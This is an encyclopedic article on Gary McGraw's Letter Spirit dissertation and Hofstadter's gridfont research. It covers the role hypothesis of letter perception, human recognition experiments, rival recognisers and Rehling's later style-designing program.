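# Gary McGraw's Letter Spirit dissertation and his early research on concepts and creativity

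## McGraw, Hofstadter's research group and the problem of designing an alphabet

Letter Spirit is a computer model of how a person designs an alphabet in a consistent style. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, conceived the project around 1980. His doctoral student Gary McGraw wrote its first working part, a program that recognises letters, and described it in his 1995 dissertation. McGraw then went into software security and now works on machine learning security. Letter Spirit used type design to explore a general question about concepts. Any reader can recognise an "a" in hundreds of typefaces, yet the shapes differ so much that it is hard to say what they have in common.

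### McGraw and the Fluid Analogies Research Group

According to his vita, McGraw earned a bachelor's degree in philosophy from the University of Virginia in 1988, with a minor in mathematics and scientific computing. He then earned a master's in computer science (1990) and a doctorate in computer science and cognitive science (1995) from Indiana University, with Hofstadter as his doctoral adviser. From summer 1990 to autumn 1995 he was a researcher at Hofstadter's laboratory, the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition, and he spent 1993–94 at a research institute in Trento, Italy.

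Hofstadter had trained as a physicist. Straight after his doctorate he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about minds and self-reference that won a Pulitzer Prize, and he then turned to computer models of thought. His students and collaborators at Indiana formed the Fluid Analogies Research Group. According to the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition's *FARG Research Overview*, all the group's projects investigate what a concept is and how people think by analogy. The group regards these questions as inseparable because it treats recognition itself as a kind of analogy. In its view, someone who sees the things on a countertop as breakfast is linking a fresh impression with memories of other breakfasts.

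The group studies these questions in microworlds, tiny artificial domains that keep a conceptual difficulty and leave out most other complications. Copycat, a program that Hofstadter developed with Melanie Mitchell between 1983 and 1990, works on puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what does xyz change to?" The obvious rule is to replace the last letter with its successor, but "z" has no successor, so the solver must interpret the change differently.

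Members of the group say in the same overview that they do not consider their work artificial-intelligence research, because they build programs to understand human minds and have no interest in making computers smarter. However, in *Letter Spirit*, the technical report that set out the project's full plan, Hofstadter and McGraw (1993) called the program primarily a cognitive model, but also an AI program that would still be interesting even if human minds turned out to work quite differently.

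Accounts of when the project began differ by a few years. Rehling (2001), the student who took over the project from McGraw, dates Hofstadter's idea to 1979 in the dissertation *Letter Spirit (part two)*. McGraw (1995), in *Letter Spirit (part one)*, puts the proposal of the domain and the first sketch of an architecture "as far back as 1980", and the research centre's own list gives 1983 as the project's start. Hofstadter was using the name by 1982. Programming began only in the early 1990s, with McGraw. The technical report followed in February 1993, and McGraw's dissertation and a chapter by Hofstadter and McGraw in the group's book *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies* both appeared in 1995.

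On his web page for the dissertation, McGraw gives its subtitle as "Emergent High-Level Perception of Gridletters Using Fluid Concepts", but in his vita he writes "Letters" instead of "Gridletters". In the autumn of 1995 he became a research scientist at Reliable Software Technologies, a Virginia company later renamed Cigital.

### Knuth's Metafont and Hofstadter's reply

The problem behind Letter Spirit emerged publicly in an argument about type design. Donald Knuth, a computer scientist at Stanford, had written Metafont, a system in which designers describe letters through drawing instructions with adjustable parameters, such as the width of a serif or the height of a crossbar. In *The Concept of a Meta-Font* (1982), Knuth argued that a single drawing reveals only a small part of what the designer had in mind. Precise instructions can capture much more because they also specify how the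 letter should change when the parameters change, so one specification yields an infinite variety of related letters. Knuth expected future type designers to explain how a design adapts instead of drawing isolated alphabets. His showpiece was a printing of Psalm 23 in which 28 parameters shift slightly from one character to the next. The psalm opens in a compact, old-fashioned face with serifs and closes in a wide, modern face without them.

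Hofstadter (1982), in *Metafont, Metamathematics, and Metaphysics*, admired the system but argued against a stronger idea that he feared readers would take from it, though he doubted that Knuth himself held it. He began with Knuth's joking question of whether anybody really needs a font one fourth of the way between Baskerville and Helvetica. Hofstadter pointed out that the joke assumes the two typefaces have the same knobs, since otherwise turning a knob could not blend them. If every pair of typefaces can blend in this way, then all typefaces share one set of knobs, and a single machine must exist whose settings produce every possible "A" and nothing else. The psalm was not evidence for such a machine, because Knuth had derived all 28 parameters from one typeface, Monotype Modern, so both ends of the psalm were variations on a single design.

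A universal "A" machine would have to meet two conditions, which Hofstadter called completeness (it can produce every true "A") and consistency (it never produces anything that is not an "A"). Either condition is easy to meet alone. A program that prints every possible pattern of dots will eventually print every "A", but also every "K" and every other shape. A machine with one knob can produce endless "A"s of one kind but miss nearly all the others. Hofstadter claimed that no finite machine can meet both conditions for any interesting category, whether "A", "chair" or "waltz". He compared this with Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, under which any consistent formal system rich enough to express arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unproved, no matter how many of the missing truths are added to the system.

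Hofstadter drew his evidence from type catalogues. The typeface Shatter is plainly a variation on Helvetica Medium Italic, and once Shatter exists a programmer can add a knob for it, but nobody describing Helvetica beforehand would have thought of that knob. Hofstadter also could not find a geometric test that all "A"s pass. People suggest "open at the bottom and closed at the top", but the "A" in the typeface Stop seems to be neither, and other "A"s have no crossbar or several.

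These examples are good evidence that any particular list of parameters will leave something out, but they do not show that no finite list could be enough. The stronger claim rests on the comparison with Gödel, which Hofstadter acknowledged was a metaphor and could not be proved.

Type designers were divided too. Littlejohn (2026), in *A Profession Provoked*, counts sixteen other responses in the journal *Visible Language*, including one from Knuth. Charles Bigelow wrote that families of systematically varied type went back centuries and that only the computer implementation was new. Gerard Unger thought parameters might sharpen studies of legibility, but held that they did not capture the gist of a design. In his closing letter, Knuth hoped that the effort to make the principles explicit would reveal "how little we really know about letterforms".

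He and Hofstadter held similar views on that point. Hofstadter thought type design was possible for computers, but that a program would have to perceive letters as well as draw them. It would also have to describe letters by conceptual parts, which he called roles and which many different shapes can fill.

### Letter and spirit

Hofstadter's reply also supplied the project's two central terms. He pictured a table with a typeface in each row and a letter of the alphabet in each column, and asked what the items in each column, and in each row, have in common. His short answers were "letter" for the column and "spirit" for the row, after the letter and the spirit of the law. In Hofstadter and McGraw's example, the "a" of Baskerville shares a letter with the "a" of Palatino and of Helvetica, and shares a spirit with the "b" and "c" of Baskerville.

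A designer who has drawn an "a" and wants a matching "e" must keep the spirit while changing the letter. Metafont handles part of this task well, since one parameter can set the serifs of a whole alphabet. The task becomes harder when a feature has no counterpart in the next letter. For example, a capital "A" may have an oddly slanted crossbar, but an "N" has no crossbar. In some typefaces the diagonal stroke of the "N" could have the odd slant instead, and in others a different part would suit better, so Hofstadter argued that no fixed table of correspondences would do. He concluded that a program would have to work on letter and spirit together, because knowing what makes an "A" depends partly on knowing how letters relate to one another.

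### The grid

The project's first goal was a program that could design full typefaces as intricate as Helvetica or Times. Hofstadter and McGraw report that this was too hard, and of little interest to cognitive science because the details of curves and tapering strokes would have obscured the questions about concepts. They therefore used a grid that Hofstadter had devised in the early 1980s.

The grid has 21 points, three across and seven down. A letter on it consists of short straight segments, each joining a point to a nearest neighbour horizontally, vertically or diagonally. Hofstadter and McGraw call these segments quanta (singular: quantum). There are 14 horizontal quanta, two in each of the seven rows; 18 vertical ones, six in each of the three columns; and 24 diagonal ones, two across each of the twelve small squares. That makes 56. Since every quantum is either on or off, a computer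 can store a shape as 56 bits, and the number of possible shapes, counting the empty grid, is

2^56 = 72,057,594,037,927,936,

or about 72 quadrillion.

The smallest possible change on the grid is one quantum, which is often enough to turn one letter into another. Hofstadter and McGraw show an "e" that becomes a "z" when it loses a quantum, and a "z" that becomes an "a" when it gains one. A similar sequence can start with a "z" of six quanta: two for the top bar, two for the long diagonal from top right to bottom left, and two for the bottom bar. Adding a quantum from the top left corner to the centre closes the upper half into a triangle, and the shape reads as an angular "e". Removing that quantum restores the "z". Adding one from the centre to the bottom right corner then closes the lower half and makes an "a".

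A letter on the grid is a gridletter, and a full set of 26 lowercase gridletters in one style is a gridfont. By 1993 people had drawn about 600 complete gridfonts and roughly 1,500 versions of "a". A page on gridfonts from Indiana University Bloomington credits the vast majority of the human-designed fonts to Hofstadter, who spent much of 1984 on them after buying his first Macintosh. A person usually needs between ten minutes and three hours to design a gridfont. Some gridfonts follow an abstract rule. Square Curl uses no diagonal quanta, and Intersect forms each letter from two crossing convex curves, except for a few letters, such as "c" and "i", where the designer had to relax the rule to keep them legible.

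A person would give the planned program one or more gridletters, called seed letters, and it would design the rest of the alphabet in the same style. The task has no single correct answer, because a few seed letters are compatible with many styles.

The grid changes the terms of the dispute with Knuth. Its 56 switches are a finite set of knobs that can produce every "a" the grid allows, so completeness is easy to achieve. Hofstadter's claim that no recipe can exhaust a category also cannot hold literally on the grid, since one could in principle list all 72 quadrillion shapes and mark the "a"s. The remaining difficulty is consistency, which requires determining which shapes are "a"s and how good each one is. Hofstadter and McGraw called this one of the hardest aspects of the project.

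They also expected readers to dismiss the grid as a toy. They answered that it removes the need for a trained hand but leaves the conceptual problem intact, or even enlarges it, because a designer with no fine details to adjust can only vary a letter by changing what makes it that letter. The two one-quantum steps from "e" to "a" support their argument. But researchers would learn little from success on the grid about the curves and stroke weights that occupy working type designers.

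### Fluid concepts and the claim about creativity

Hofstadter and McGraw call concepts "fluid" if they are flexible and sensitive to context. A fluid concept has no sharp boundary. Its links to other concepts grow shorter or longer depending on the situation, and when it does not fit, a close neighbour can slip into its place. Hofstadter's reply to Knuth gives the everyday example of someone asking in 1982 who the First Lady of Britain is. Britain splits the American President's role between the monarch and the Prime Minister, and at the time women held both posts. Nobody fits the description of a president's wife, but there are two reasonable candidates if "wife" is allowed to slip to "husband". Replacing the crossbar of an "A" with the diagonal of an "N" is the same kind of slippage.

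The founding claim of Letter Spirit is that creativity is "an automatic outcome" of concepts that are sufficiently flexible and context-sensitive. On this view, creativity needs no special faculty, and a program with the right sort of concepts for letters and style should be inventive just by using them. Hofstadter and McGraw present this as the belief that motivates the work and offer no proof of it. The claim is also hard to refute, since a defender can always blame a program's failure on concepts that were not "sufficiently" flexible. Researchers could, however, build such concepts and look at what the program drew.

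Of the four cooperating parts in the Letter Spirit design, McGraw built the Examiner, which identifies which of the 26 letters a gridletter represents. He started there because a program that cannot perceive letters has to rely on its user to judge what it produces. At the end of his dissertation work, the program could recognise many letters but was, in McGraw's words, "still very far from being able to create any". *Letter Spirit*, the project page of the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition, credits McGraw with the Examiner and John Rehling with the first mostly complete version of the program. In 2001, Rehling judged that the finished program met many of the original goals, "but far from all".

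## Letters as sets of roles, and the program that tested the idea

The Examiner had to recognise letters in unfamiliar styles, which a list of acceptable shapes could not cover, so McGraw built it on the role hypothesis, a claim about how people store letters in memory. Under this hypothesis, a reader's concept of "b" is a small set of roles and the relations between them. McGraw, Rehling and Goldstone (1994), in *Letter Perception*, describe a role as a set of ideas about which shapes are acceptable for one part of a letter, how far a shape can stretch and still count, and how the part combines with others. One common "a", for example, has a role for a curved bar on the right, like the handle of an umbrella, and another for a small c-like curve below it. Roles, like letters, have fuzzy boundaries, but a role such as a post is easier to describe than a whole letter such as "b".

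A letter can have several sets of roles. McGraw and Hofstadter (1996), in *Emergent Letter Perception*, drew three common ways to divide "b", each with two roles. Rehling's later version of the program stores two sets of roles for the letter. In one, a post on the left closes the open side of a bowl. In the other, the post stands beside a closed loop. The relations between the parts matter as much as the parts, because a good post next to a good loop can still look more like "lo" than "b".

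### How the program reads a "b"

McGraw's program, the role model, uses sixteen types of codelets, very small programs that each make one local change or check. On the group's main set of test letters, a run used 1,389 codelets on average.

In a plain "b" of ten quanta, four run down the left side from the top of the grid to the baseline, and six form a square bowl to the right of the lower half. Codelets first put "glue" where quanta meet, usually more at straight joints than at corners. The post therefore holds together well, while the corners of the bowl and its junctions with the post are weak. The program then "shakes" the shape, breaking it at random, most often at weak joints. The resulting parts usually have two to four quanta each. Here they might be the post, a four-quantum piece made of the bowl's top and right side, and a two-quantum bar from the bottom of the bowl.

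Other codelets label each part with simple properties such as length, curvature and position. Each label has a number for how well it applies. The labels activate roles without referring to letters. "Left-side", "straight", "skinny" and "tall" together activate the left-post role, which occurs in "b", "h", "k" and sometimes "l". If a part activates no role strongly, codelets break it up and its quanta go through the gluing again.

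The four-quantum piece is a problem because on its own it could be the arch of an "h". At this stage the roles begin to affect the parts. Codelets can make a part fit a role better by moving a quantum or two to it from a neighbouring part. If they move the bottom bar to the larger piece, it becomes a complete bowl.

Filled roles then activate whole letters. The post activates "b", "h" and "k", and the bowl activates "b". Codelets check the relations between roles and reduce the activation of any letter whose roles are empty or wrongly arranged, so "h" loses activation because the shape has no arch, and "k" because it has no arms. If one letter has clearly more activation than the others, the program chooses it. If two are close, the program rejects the shape as ambiguous. In borderline cases, it decides at random whether to choose the leading letter or reject the shape.

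The program returns the winning letter, its parts, and a record of how each part departs from the norms of its role. A "t", for instance, might have a crossbar that is too short or tilted. The full Letter Spirit program would need these norm violations to carry a style from one letter to the next.

In practice the stages overlap. Codelets of every type sit in a pool that McGraw called the Coderack, and the program picks the next one at random, weighted by urgency. A codelet's urgency is a number that depends on how well its likely effect fits the structures already built. Promising interpretations develop faster, but the program still explores unlikely ones to some extent. Each codelet has such a small effect that no single one is essential. Because selection is random, two runs on the same letter can end differently.

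McGraw took this design from Copycat, the group's program for letter-string puzzles. He and Hofstadter trace many of the ideas in both programs to Hearsay II, an earlier speech-understanding system that used evidence from the sound and expectations about the meaning at the same time. They place their model of roles between symbolic AI and neural networks. Its behaviour emerges from many small parallel actions, as in a network, but it builds explicit structures that other parts of a program can inspect and change.

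### How people read gridletters

McGraw and colleagues tested whether people use roles by showing gridletters to 35 students and staff at Indiana University, none of whom worked with fonts. Each letter appeared in thick lines over a faint drawing of the whole grid and stayed on the screen until the participant pressed a key to identify it. The instructions stressed accuracy over speed. The set contained 389 normal letters and 156 letters from six gridfonts, most of them heavily stylised. Twenty-one people saw four of the gridfonts and fourteen saw all six, which gave 17,983 trials in total.

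People identified 84.0% of the letters correctly, with individual scores between 63.7% and 95.6%. They got 90.1% of the normal letters right, in 1.46 seconds on average, but 68.7% of the gridfont letters, in 2.80 seconds. People took longer on letters that drew a greater number of different answers (a correlation of 0.85). Two very strange letters each drew fourteen different answers.

The researchers argued that a letter is harder to read when its parts fill their roles poorly, and that the number of quanta does not explain the difficulty. They reported a statistically insignificant correlation of 0.59 between the number of quanta and reaction time. However, their published averages show that this correlation covers only seven groups, the normal letters and the six gridfonts. Among the six gridfonts alone, the same averages give a correlation of 0.94. People took an average of 3.79 seconds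 to read a letter in Bowtie, which has 7.65 quanta per letter, and 1.95 seconds in Hint Four, which has 4.92. The normal letters support the researchers' claim better, because they average 6.97 quanta and were still the quickest to read.

The errors gave a more direct test. The researchers averaged all the examples of each letter into a "blurred prototype", a list of 56 numbers giving the share of examples in which each quantum is on. They then grouped the prototypes by the ordinary geometric distance between them. If people compared letters only by raw shape, they would mostly confuse letters whose prototypes are close together.

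| Pair | Close in raw shape? | How often people confused them |
|---|---|---|
| u and v | No | 16.30% |
| g and q | Yes | 10.95% |
| i and l | No | 7.95% |
| n and r | No | 4.05% |
| m and n | Yes | 2.70% |
| b and h | Yes | 1.30% |
| c and o | Yes | 0.65% |
| e and s | Yes | 0.20% |

Each percentage is the average of the error rates in both directions. For example, people read 19.9% of the "v"s as "u" and 12.7% of the "u"s as "v".

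McGraw and colleagues read this pattern as evidence for roles. In their account, "n" and "r" both have a stem on the left and a curve that leaves it near the top, so a reader has to judge how far down the curve comes to tell them apart. The letters "e" and "s" share many quanta but differ in their roles. The letters "g" and "q" share a bowl and a descender on the right, and the researchers thought these shared roles explained both their similar shapes and the confusion between them.

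The data are hard to explain by overlap of quanta alone. The case for roles is weaker, because the researchers had no independent measure of how similar two sets of roles are. They explained the frequent confusion of "n" with "r" by the similarity of the letters' roles. But "b" and "h" also have similar roles and are rarely confused, which the researchers suggested is because the similarity makes people pay special attention to whether the bottom is closed. The account predicts little if similar roles can explain both frequent and rare confusions.

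Rehling describes a later attempt to fill this gap with a numerical measure based on simplified roles. The measure assigns a penalty to each change needed to turn one letter's parts into another's, such as adding a part or making it curvier. Its predictions correlated at 0.88 with the confusions in the 1994 data, compared with 0.37 for a measure based on overlapping shape. However, five of its weights had been adjusted to fit those same data.

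Rehling then tested both measures on new data. Thirty-eight undergraduates saw the gridletters for 17, 50 or 117 milliseconds, after which the whole grid lit up to mask them. The shape measure predicted errors better at 17 milliseconds (0.597 against 0.509), and the role-like measure did at 117 milliseconds (0.686 against 0.535). Two earlier versions of the experiment, with mostly longer exposures, had not shown this pattern. Rehling concluded that people have a fast process that compares whole shapes and a slower one that uses parts, and limited the role hypothesis to the slower, conscious kind of perception. Confusions between "u" and "v" support this division, because they rose from 11.0% at the shortest exposure to 16.6% at the longest, whereas extra viewing time should help a reader who is only comparing shapes.

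Another experiment in McGraw's dissertation tested how people break letters into parts. According to McGraw and Hofstadter, participants preferred parts that matched roles over parts that scored better under the psychologist Stephen Palmer's general rules of visual grouping. The preference disappeared when the researchers flipped and inverted the letters so that they no longer looked like letters. This is stronger evidence for roles than the confusions are, because the shapes kept their geometry and lost only their identity as letters.

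### The program compared with people

McGraw and Hofstadter compared the role model's answers with those from the 1994 experiment.

| Letters | People correct | Role model correct | Correlation between their answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80.1% | 76.6% | 0.887 |
| Normal | 85.0% | 93.8% | 0.951 |
| Stylised | 65.4% | 51.4% | 0.727 |

The human scores are lower than in the 1994 paper partly because McGraw and Hofstadter calculated a percentage for each of the 26 letters and averaged them, so a letter with nine examples counts as much as one with twenty-four. They probably also left out some easy letters. They say the full set has 544 letters, but the number of data points in their correlations corresponds to 414. Rehling reports the same human score of 80.1% for a test set that excluded the easy letters the group had used to train other programs.

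To calculate the correlations, McGraw and Hofstadter made one table for people and one for the program. Each table has a row for every test letter and a column for each of the 26 possible answers, and each cell holds the share of responses that gave that answer. They considered the high correlations important because errors tend to reveal how a system works. But judging by the number of data points, the tables include the correct answers as well as the errors, so any accurate program would match people in most cells.

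The size of this effect can be calculated for an imaginary program that never makes a mistake. Each row adds up to 1, so the average cell in both tables is 1/26. The correlation between the perfect program and people is then

r = (26a − 1) / (5√(26S − 1)),

where a is the average share of people's answers that are correct. S measures how far people agree: for each letter, square the share of people who gave each answer and add up the squares, then average over the letters. S is at most 1, which happens only when everyone gives the same answer to each letter, so r is at least (26a − 1)/25. With the published human scores, a program with no errors to compare would still reach at least 0.79 on all letters, 0.84 on normal letters and 0.64 on stylised ones. The real figures would be higher, because people disagreed.

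On their own, the role model's correlations are therefore weak evidence that it makes human-like mistakes. A better test would leave out the correct answers, or compare the role model with other programs of similar accuracy, which the group had built.

### Rival recognisers

In *Recognition of Gridletters* (1993), McGraw and Drasin compared three simpler programs on letters left out of their training. Dumrec compares a new letter with stored examples. It counts the quanta they share and checks features such as angles, closed shapes, loose ends and the part of the grid with the most quanta. It then adds up the matches, using weights the researchers set by hand. Netrec is a small neural network with 56 inputs, one for each quantum, and 26 outputs, one for each letter. It learns by adjusting its connections to reduce its errors on training examples. FnetRec adds nine smaller networks to the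 same basic design, each trained to detect one feature, such as a letter's height or its number of loose ends.

In a summary of the paper, Prasangsit (1999) reports scores of 74.3% for Dumrec, 72.84% for FnetRec and 70.45% for Netrec. McGraw and Drasin had expected the feature detectors to help FnetRec much more than they did. The programs made different mistakes. Dumrec got every "o" in the test set wrong, probably because of a badly chosen weight for closed shapes, while the networks often misread "h" as "b" or "k". McGraw and Drasin thought all three too inaccurate for Letter Spirit and suggested that Dumrec's features were too low-level. They expected higher-level features such as roles to work better.

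Roles did not clearly improve accuracy. Rehling lists a version of the network, Netrec+, at 79.2% on the test set without training letters. The role model probably scored its 76.6% on the same set, since the human score is the same in both cases.

The comparison of errors favoured the role model. McGraw and Hofstadter say that the correlations between its errors and people's compared well with those of simple neural networks and a brute-force symbolic program. In the dissertation, McGraw also compared the programs' errors with those that different theories of letter recognition predict, and found that Dumrec and Netrec behaved like systems that match templates and low-level features. Accuracy alone cannot easily explain the role model's advantage, because Netrec+ was about as accurate. This comparison between programs supports the role hypothesis better than the size of the role model's own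 correlations does.

### The trouble with stylised letters

McGraw wanted a model of flexible perception, so the most important part of the test is the stylised letters, which call for that flexibility. The program was more accurate than people on normal letters but much less accurate on stylised ones. Its accuracy fell by 42.4 percentage points between normal and stylised letters, while people's fell by 19.6.

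A separate test used 88 versions of "a" from the group's book. McGraw and Hofstadter ran the program at least ten times on each and arranged the letters like a target, with those it always recognised in the centre and those it never recognised outside the rings. They were pleased with the variety in the centre. Judging by eye, they found that most of the failures were at the fringes of the category, though a few exceptions disappointed them. Because the test relied on their own judgment, it illustrates the program's range but does not compare it with people's.

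Some of the failures came from how the program handled parts and had little to do with the idea of roles. Each part had to be continuous, so the program could not read letters with gaps in their strokes. McGraw suggested letting it "hallucinate" the missing quanta. Two parts also could not share a quantum, so even Rehling's later version could never recognise the "x" in the gridfont Flournoy Ranch, where both strokes need the same quantum.

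Rehling's 1999 revision identified 93.5% of the full set of letters, compared with 82.4% for McGraw's version and 84.0% for people, and needed 408 codelets per run instead of 1,389. It kept the roles but added information about how each part should touch its neighbours, and it used a quick guess from the letter's overall shape to decide where to cut first. A program based on roles could therefore read many stylised letters well, but roles do not explain all of its success, because the guess from overall shape alone was correct for 65.6% of the test letters. Because the revised program outperformed people, it was also a less direct model of the participants in the 1994 experiment, and Rehling described it as closer to an expert reader.

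The program still made mistakes that people would not. Rehling ran it on 23 gridfonts. It recognised every letter of the plain Standard Square but none from Three-D, which depends on seeing flat lines as solid objects. In the gridfont Slant, it read an obvious "b" as a "d". A loose end at the upper right led it to guess "d" first. It then divided the letter into parts to fit that guess, and the parts matched "d" just well enough to be accepted. Rehling called this "tunnel vision". The program stopped at the first acceptable answer, so it never compared "d" with the much better "b".

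## What the project claimed about style and creativity

The Examiner could only read letters, but the project aimed to build a program that designs them. Hofstadter and McGraw therefore needed a standard for judging whether such a program was creative or just produced new shapes. In their 1993 report, they complained that many supposed models of creativity "don't know anything about what they are doing", meaning that the programs had no knowledge of their subject and no internal record of their own actions and products.

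### Six requirements for a creative program

Their main example was DAFFODIL, a typeface program from 1986. A person describes each letter using a few types of stroke and supplies an ornament for each of the ten or twenty stroke types. DAFFODIL then replaces every stroke with its ornament, producing 26 new shapes. The result looks like a new typeface, but Hofstadter and McGraw thought that comparing this process with human design was a serious error. They listed six failings of DAFFODIL and then six requirements for a creative design program. They did not pair the two lists, but the items match closely.

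| A creative program must | What DAFFODIL does |
|---|---|
| Make its own decisions instead of carrying out a person's | Puts ornaments that a person designed where the strokes were, and decides nothing |
| Have rich knowledge, with explicit links between concepts | Stores a few stroke names per letter and nothing about how letters are related |
| Have flexible concepts that depend on context | Uses letter descriptions that come from outside and never change |
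| Play with ideas at a deep conceptual level, not a shallow geometric one | Treats style as surface decoration |
| Judge its drafts and accept, reject or improve them | Cannot tell whether a shape looks like an "A", is ugly or suits the other letters |
| Approach a good result gradually, alternating suggestions with judgments | Makes one pass and stops |

The requirement that a program make its own decisions is the most controversial, because every program follows instructions that people wrote. Hofstadter and McGraw answered that a program makes its own decisions if it meets the other five requirements. A critic can therefore settle the matter by examining the program, without deciding whether machines have a will.

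Hofstadter and McGraw also said that the unpredictable interaction of the program's parts would amount to making decisions. Unpredictability cannot be enough, since a version of DAFFODIL that chose its ornaments at random would also be unpredictable. The argument then rests on the five requirements, which they did not show to be sufficient. In *Perception and Creation of Diverse Alphabetic Styles*, a shorter symposium paper, they left out one of the five, deep conceptual play, and said that the other four answer the question. In his dissertation, McGraw included it again among five attributes that give a program autonomy.

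### Style as norm violation

In the project's theory, a norm violation becomes part of a style when the designer applies it to other letters. If a "t" has its crossbar one row higher on the grid than usual, the designer can make the same change to "f", which also has a crossbar. An "h" has no crossbar, so the designer has to find a role that is similar enough to a crossbar and can move up without spoiling the letter. The arch is a good candidate because it also meets a post, and its top normally runs along the same row as the crossbar of a "t". Raising the arch by one row extends the style to the "h" and leaves a short piece of post above the arch. Raising it by another row brings it level with the top of the post, which makes the letter look like an oversized "n".

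Hofstadter and McGraw described this conflict in terms of two forces. An "incentric" force pulls a shape towards the centre of its letter category, which makes it easier to recognise. An "eccentric" force pushes it away from the centre so that it fits the style. Human designers sometimes favour style over legibility. In the gridfont Poise, the "k", "r", "w" and "z" are surprisingly weak examples of their letters because the designer kept them consistent with the rest.

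The planned program would record four kinds of information about a style:

- A role trait is a norm violation attached to one role, so that it can appear in every letter with that role. For example, all the posts in a gridfont might zigzag.
- A motif is a shape that recurs in many letters, such as the hexagon in the gridfont Benzene. Some styles allow a letter to rotate or reflect the motif, or to use only part of it.
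- An abstract rule is a constraint that does not involve any particular shape. It might forbid diagonal quanta, or require every letter to consist of two separate pieces.
- A level of enforcement is how strictly the style applies a trait, motif or rule. The program would apply each new one strictly until a letter came into serious conflict with it.

In the plan, the style could also change as the alphabet grew. Fitting the style to each new letter's structure produces features that the program can reuse in later letters. If the seed and the first new letter both happen to lack vertical strokes, the program might detect this and ban vertical strokes from later letters. In another run with the same two letters, it might fail to detect the pattern and develop a different style.

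### The planned design loop

The plan divided the work among four parts. The Imaginer would suggest how to fill a letter's roles, without reference to the grid. It could propose a norm violation, such as a short crossbar, or regroup the roles entirely, for example by treating "x" as two angle brackets touching back to back instead of two crossing slashes. The Drafter would turn the suggestion into quanta. The Examiner would then check which letter the shape resembled, and the Adjudicator, which McGraw's dissertation calls the Abstractor, would check whether it fitted the style. If either check failed, the Imaginer would receive a diagnosis and revise its suggestion. Hofstadter and McGraw called this "the central feedback loop of creativity".

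Their example starts with a seed "f" that has no crossbar. The Examiner still recognises the "f" from its post and hook, and records the missing crossbar as its main norm violation. The Imaginer applies the same idea to "t", and the Drafter draws a plain vertical line. The Examiner classifies the line as an "l" and finds that nothing filled the crossbar role. The Imaginer then searches for concepts close to "suppress" and finds "underdo", which the program defines as reducing a role's key dimension, in this case the crossbar's length. The Drafter gives the "t" a crossbar of one quantum instead of two, which keeps some of the style and makes the letter readable.

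Hofstadter and McGraw called the move from "suppress" to "underdo" the key creative breakthrough. But they were describing how the program should work, and nobody had yet built the Imaginer.

The example also shows why McGraw put perception first. Without the Examiner, the program would have kept a "t" that was really an "l". McGraw used the word "blind" for a program that leaves this judgment to its user. Hofstadter and McGraw made the same criticism of AM and Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's programs for mathematical discovery, because people had to pick out the worthwhile conjectures. They also thought Aaron, Harold Cohen's drawing program, never perceived its own pictures.

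This is a strong argument about who deserves credit for the choices. It does not prove that every creative program must judge its own work, because a program could in principle produce good designs on its first attempt. In a 1997 abstract, Rehling and Hofstadter replied that people and machines are unlikely to have this ability, and that artists need to appreciate art because they have to revise.

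### The program Rehling built

McGraw admitted in the dissertation that his program could not yet create letters. Rehling revised the Examiner, wrote an Adjudicator and a Drafter, and joined the three in a loop. The 1997 abstract still lists the Imaginer among the parts, but Rehling's finished program does not include it. The program therefore cannot regroup the roles of a letter to invent a new way of seeing it. The loop also runs the modules one at a time, whereas in the original plan their work would overlap.

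The program first reads the seed letters and records their stylistic properties in a memory with six levels. Properties that recur tend to rise to higher levels, where they have more influence. The program then repeatedly picks a letter, usually one that still lacks a good version, and drafts it. The Drafter can adapt a whole letter, for example by reflecting a "b" to make a "d", or borrow a part from another letter. It can also draw a part one quantum at a time, with some codelets adding weight to possible next quanta that fit the letter and others to those that fit the style.

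The Examiner and Adjudicator score each draft, and the program keeps the best version of each letter. A normal run has up to 300 drafts, or about 14 for each letter when there are five seeds. The drafting becomes more random as the run goes on, and if a letter keeps failing, the program gives style less weight when drawing it. In one run, the program needed twenty attempts at a "v" for the gridfont Standard Square and had to reduce the weight of style until the Drafter was free to use diagonals.

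In some versions of the program, a letter that scores well enough can become a new seed and change the style. Rehling called this promotion and compared three settings on five gridfonts. The average combined scores, where lower is better, were about 42 with strict promotion, 43 with none and 46 with easy promotion. Rehling considered the differences subtle but used strict promotion in the standard version. Easy promotion could make mistakes permanent. In the gridfont House, it produced three letters that pointed down but should have pointed up to match the style.

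### What the tests showed

The main test used "b", "c", "e", "f" and "g" from 15 human-designed gridfonts as seeds. Rehling left out another eight gridfonts because the Examiner could not read them reliably enough, so the results do not cover some of the most difficult styles. The table gives five of the results, and its last column shows how many of the 21 new letters were identical to the human designer's.

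| Gridfont | Letter score | Style score | Identical letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Square | 15.0 | 10.0 | 10 |
| Benzene Right | 18.6 | 26.1 | 9 |
| Shorts | 16.6 | 11.7 | 3 |
| Flournoy Ranch | 17.2 | 49.1 | 1 |
| Hint Four | 13.4 | 55.0 | 1 |

The scores come from the program's own Examiner and Adjudicator, an arrangement Rehling compared to "letting the inmates run the asylum". Rehling reduced the bias by having the Adjudicator learn each style again before the final scoring. But the two modules had already used their scores to choose the letters, which partly explains the good scores. Style scores are also hard to compare between gridfonts. Shorts, for example, scored well because the Adjudicator favours square shapes, even though it did not properly capture the shortness that defines the style.

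The number of identical letters does not depend on the program's judgment. Across all 15 gridfonts, Rehling's figures add up to 69 identical letters out of 315, or 22%. This measure is too strict, since a different letter can suit the style just as well or better.

In a later conference paper, Rehling and Hofstadter judged the results for five gridfonts by eye. They found that all but perhaps five of 105 new letters were easy to recognise, and about 30% were identical to the human designer's. Each gridfont had a visible general style, but a few letters in each showed little or none of it. In Shorts, for instance, the program drew a tall "d" among letters with short posts.

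In separate tests, the program was better at recognizing letters, which was the Examiner's job, than at judging style, which was the Adjudicator's. When Rehling had the Adjudicator choose the letter that belonged to a given style, it was right about 60% of the time on sets that included some subtle styles, and 85% or more on simple ones.

Judging and revising improved the designs. Rehling gave the program 14 letters of the gridfont Hunt Four, in a test originally set for a neural network. A single pass by the Drafter reproduced five of the human designer's other 12 letters, and the full loop of drafting, judging and revising reproduced seven. The full loop also removed almost all of the Drafter's weak letters, which was the larger difference.

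However, the improvement soon levelled off. Rehling ran the program for 3,000 drafts on Benzene Right, which took about two weeks. The final score was 44.5, compared with 44.4 for a run of 300 drafts. Rehling preferred the longer run's version of four letters and the shorter run's version of about three.

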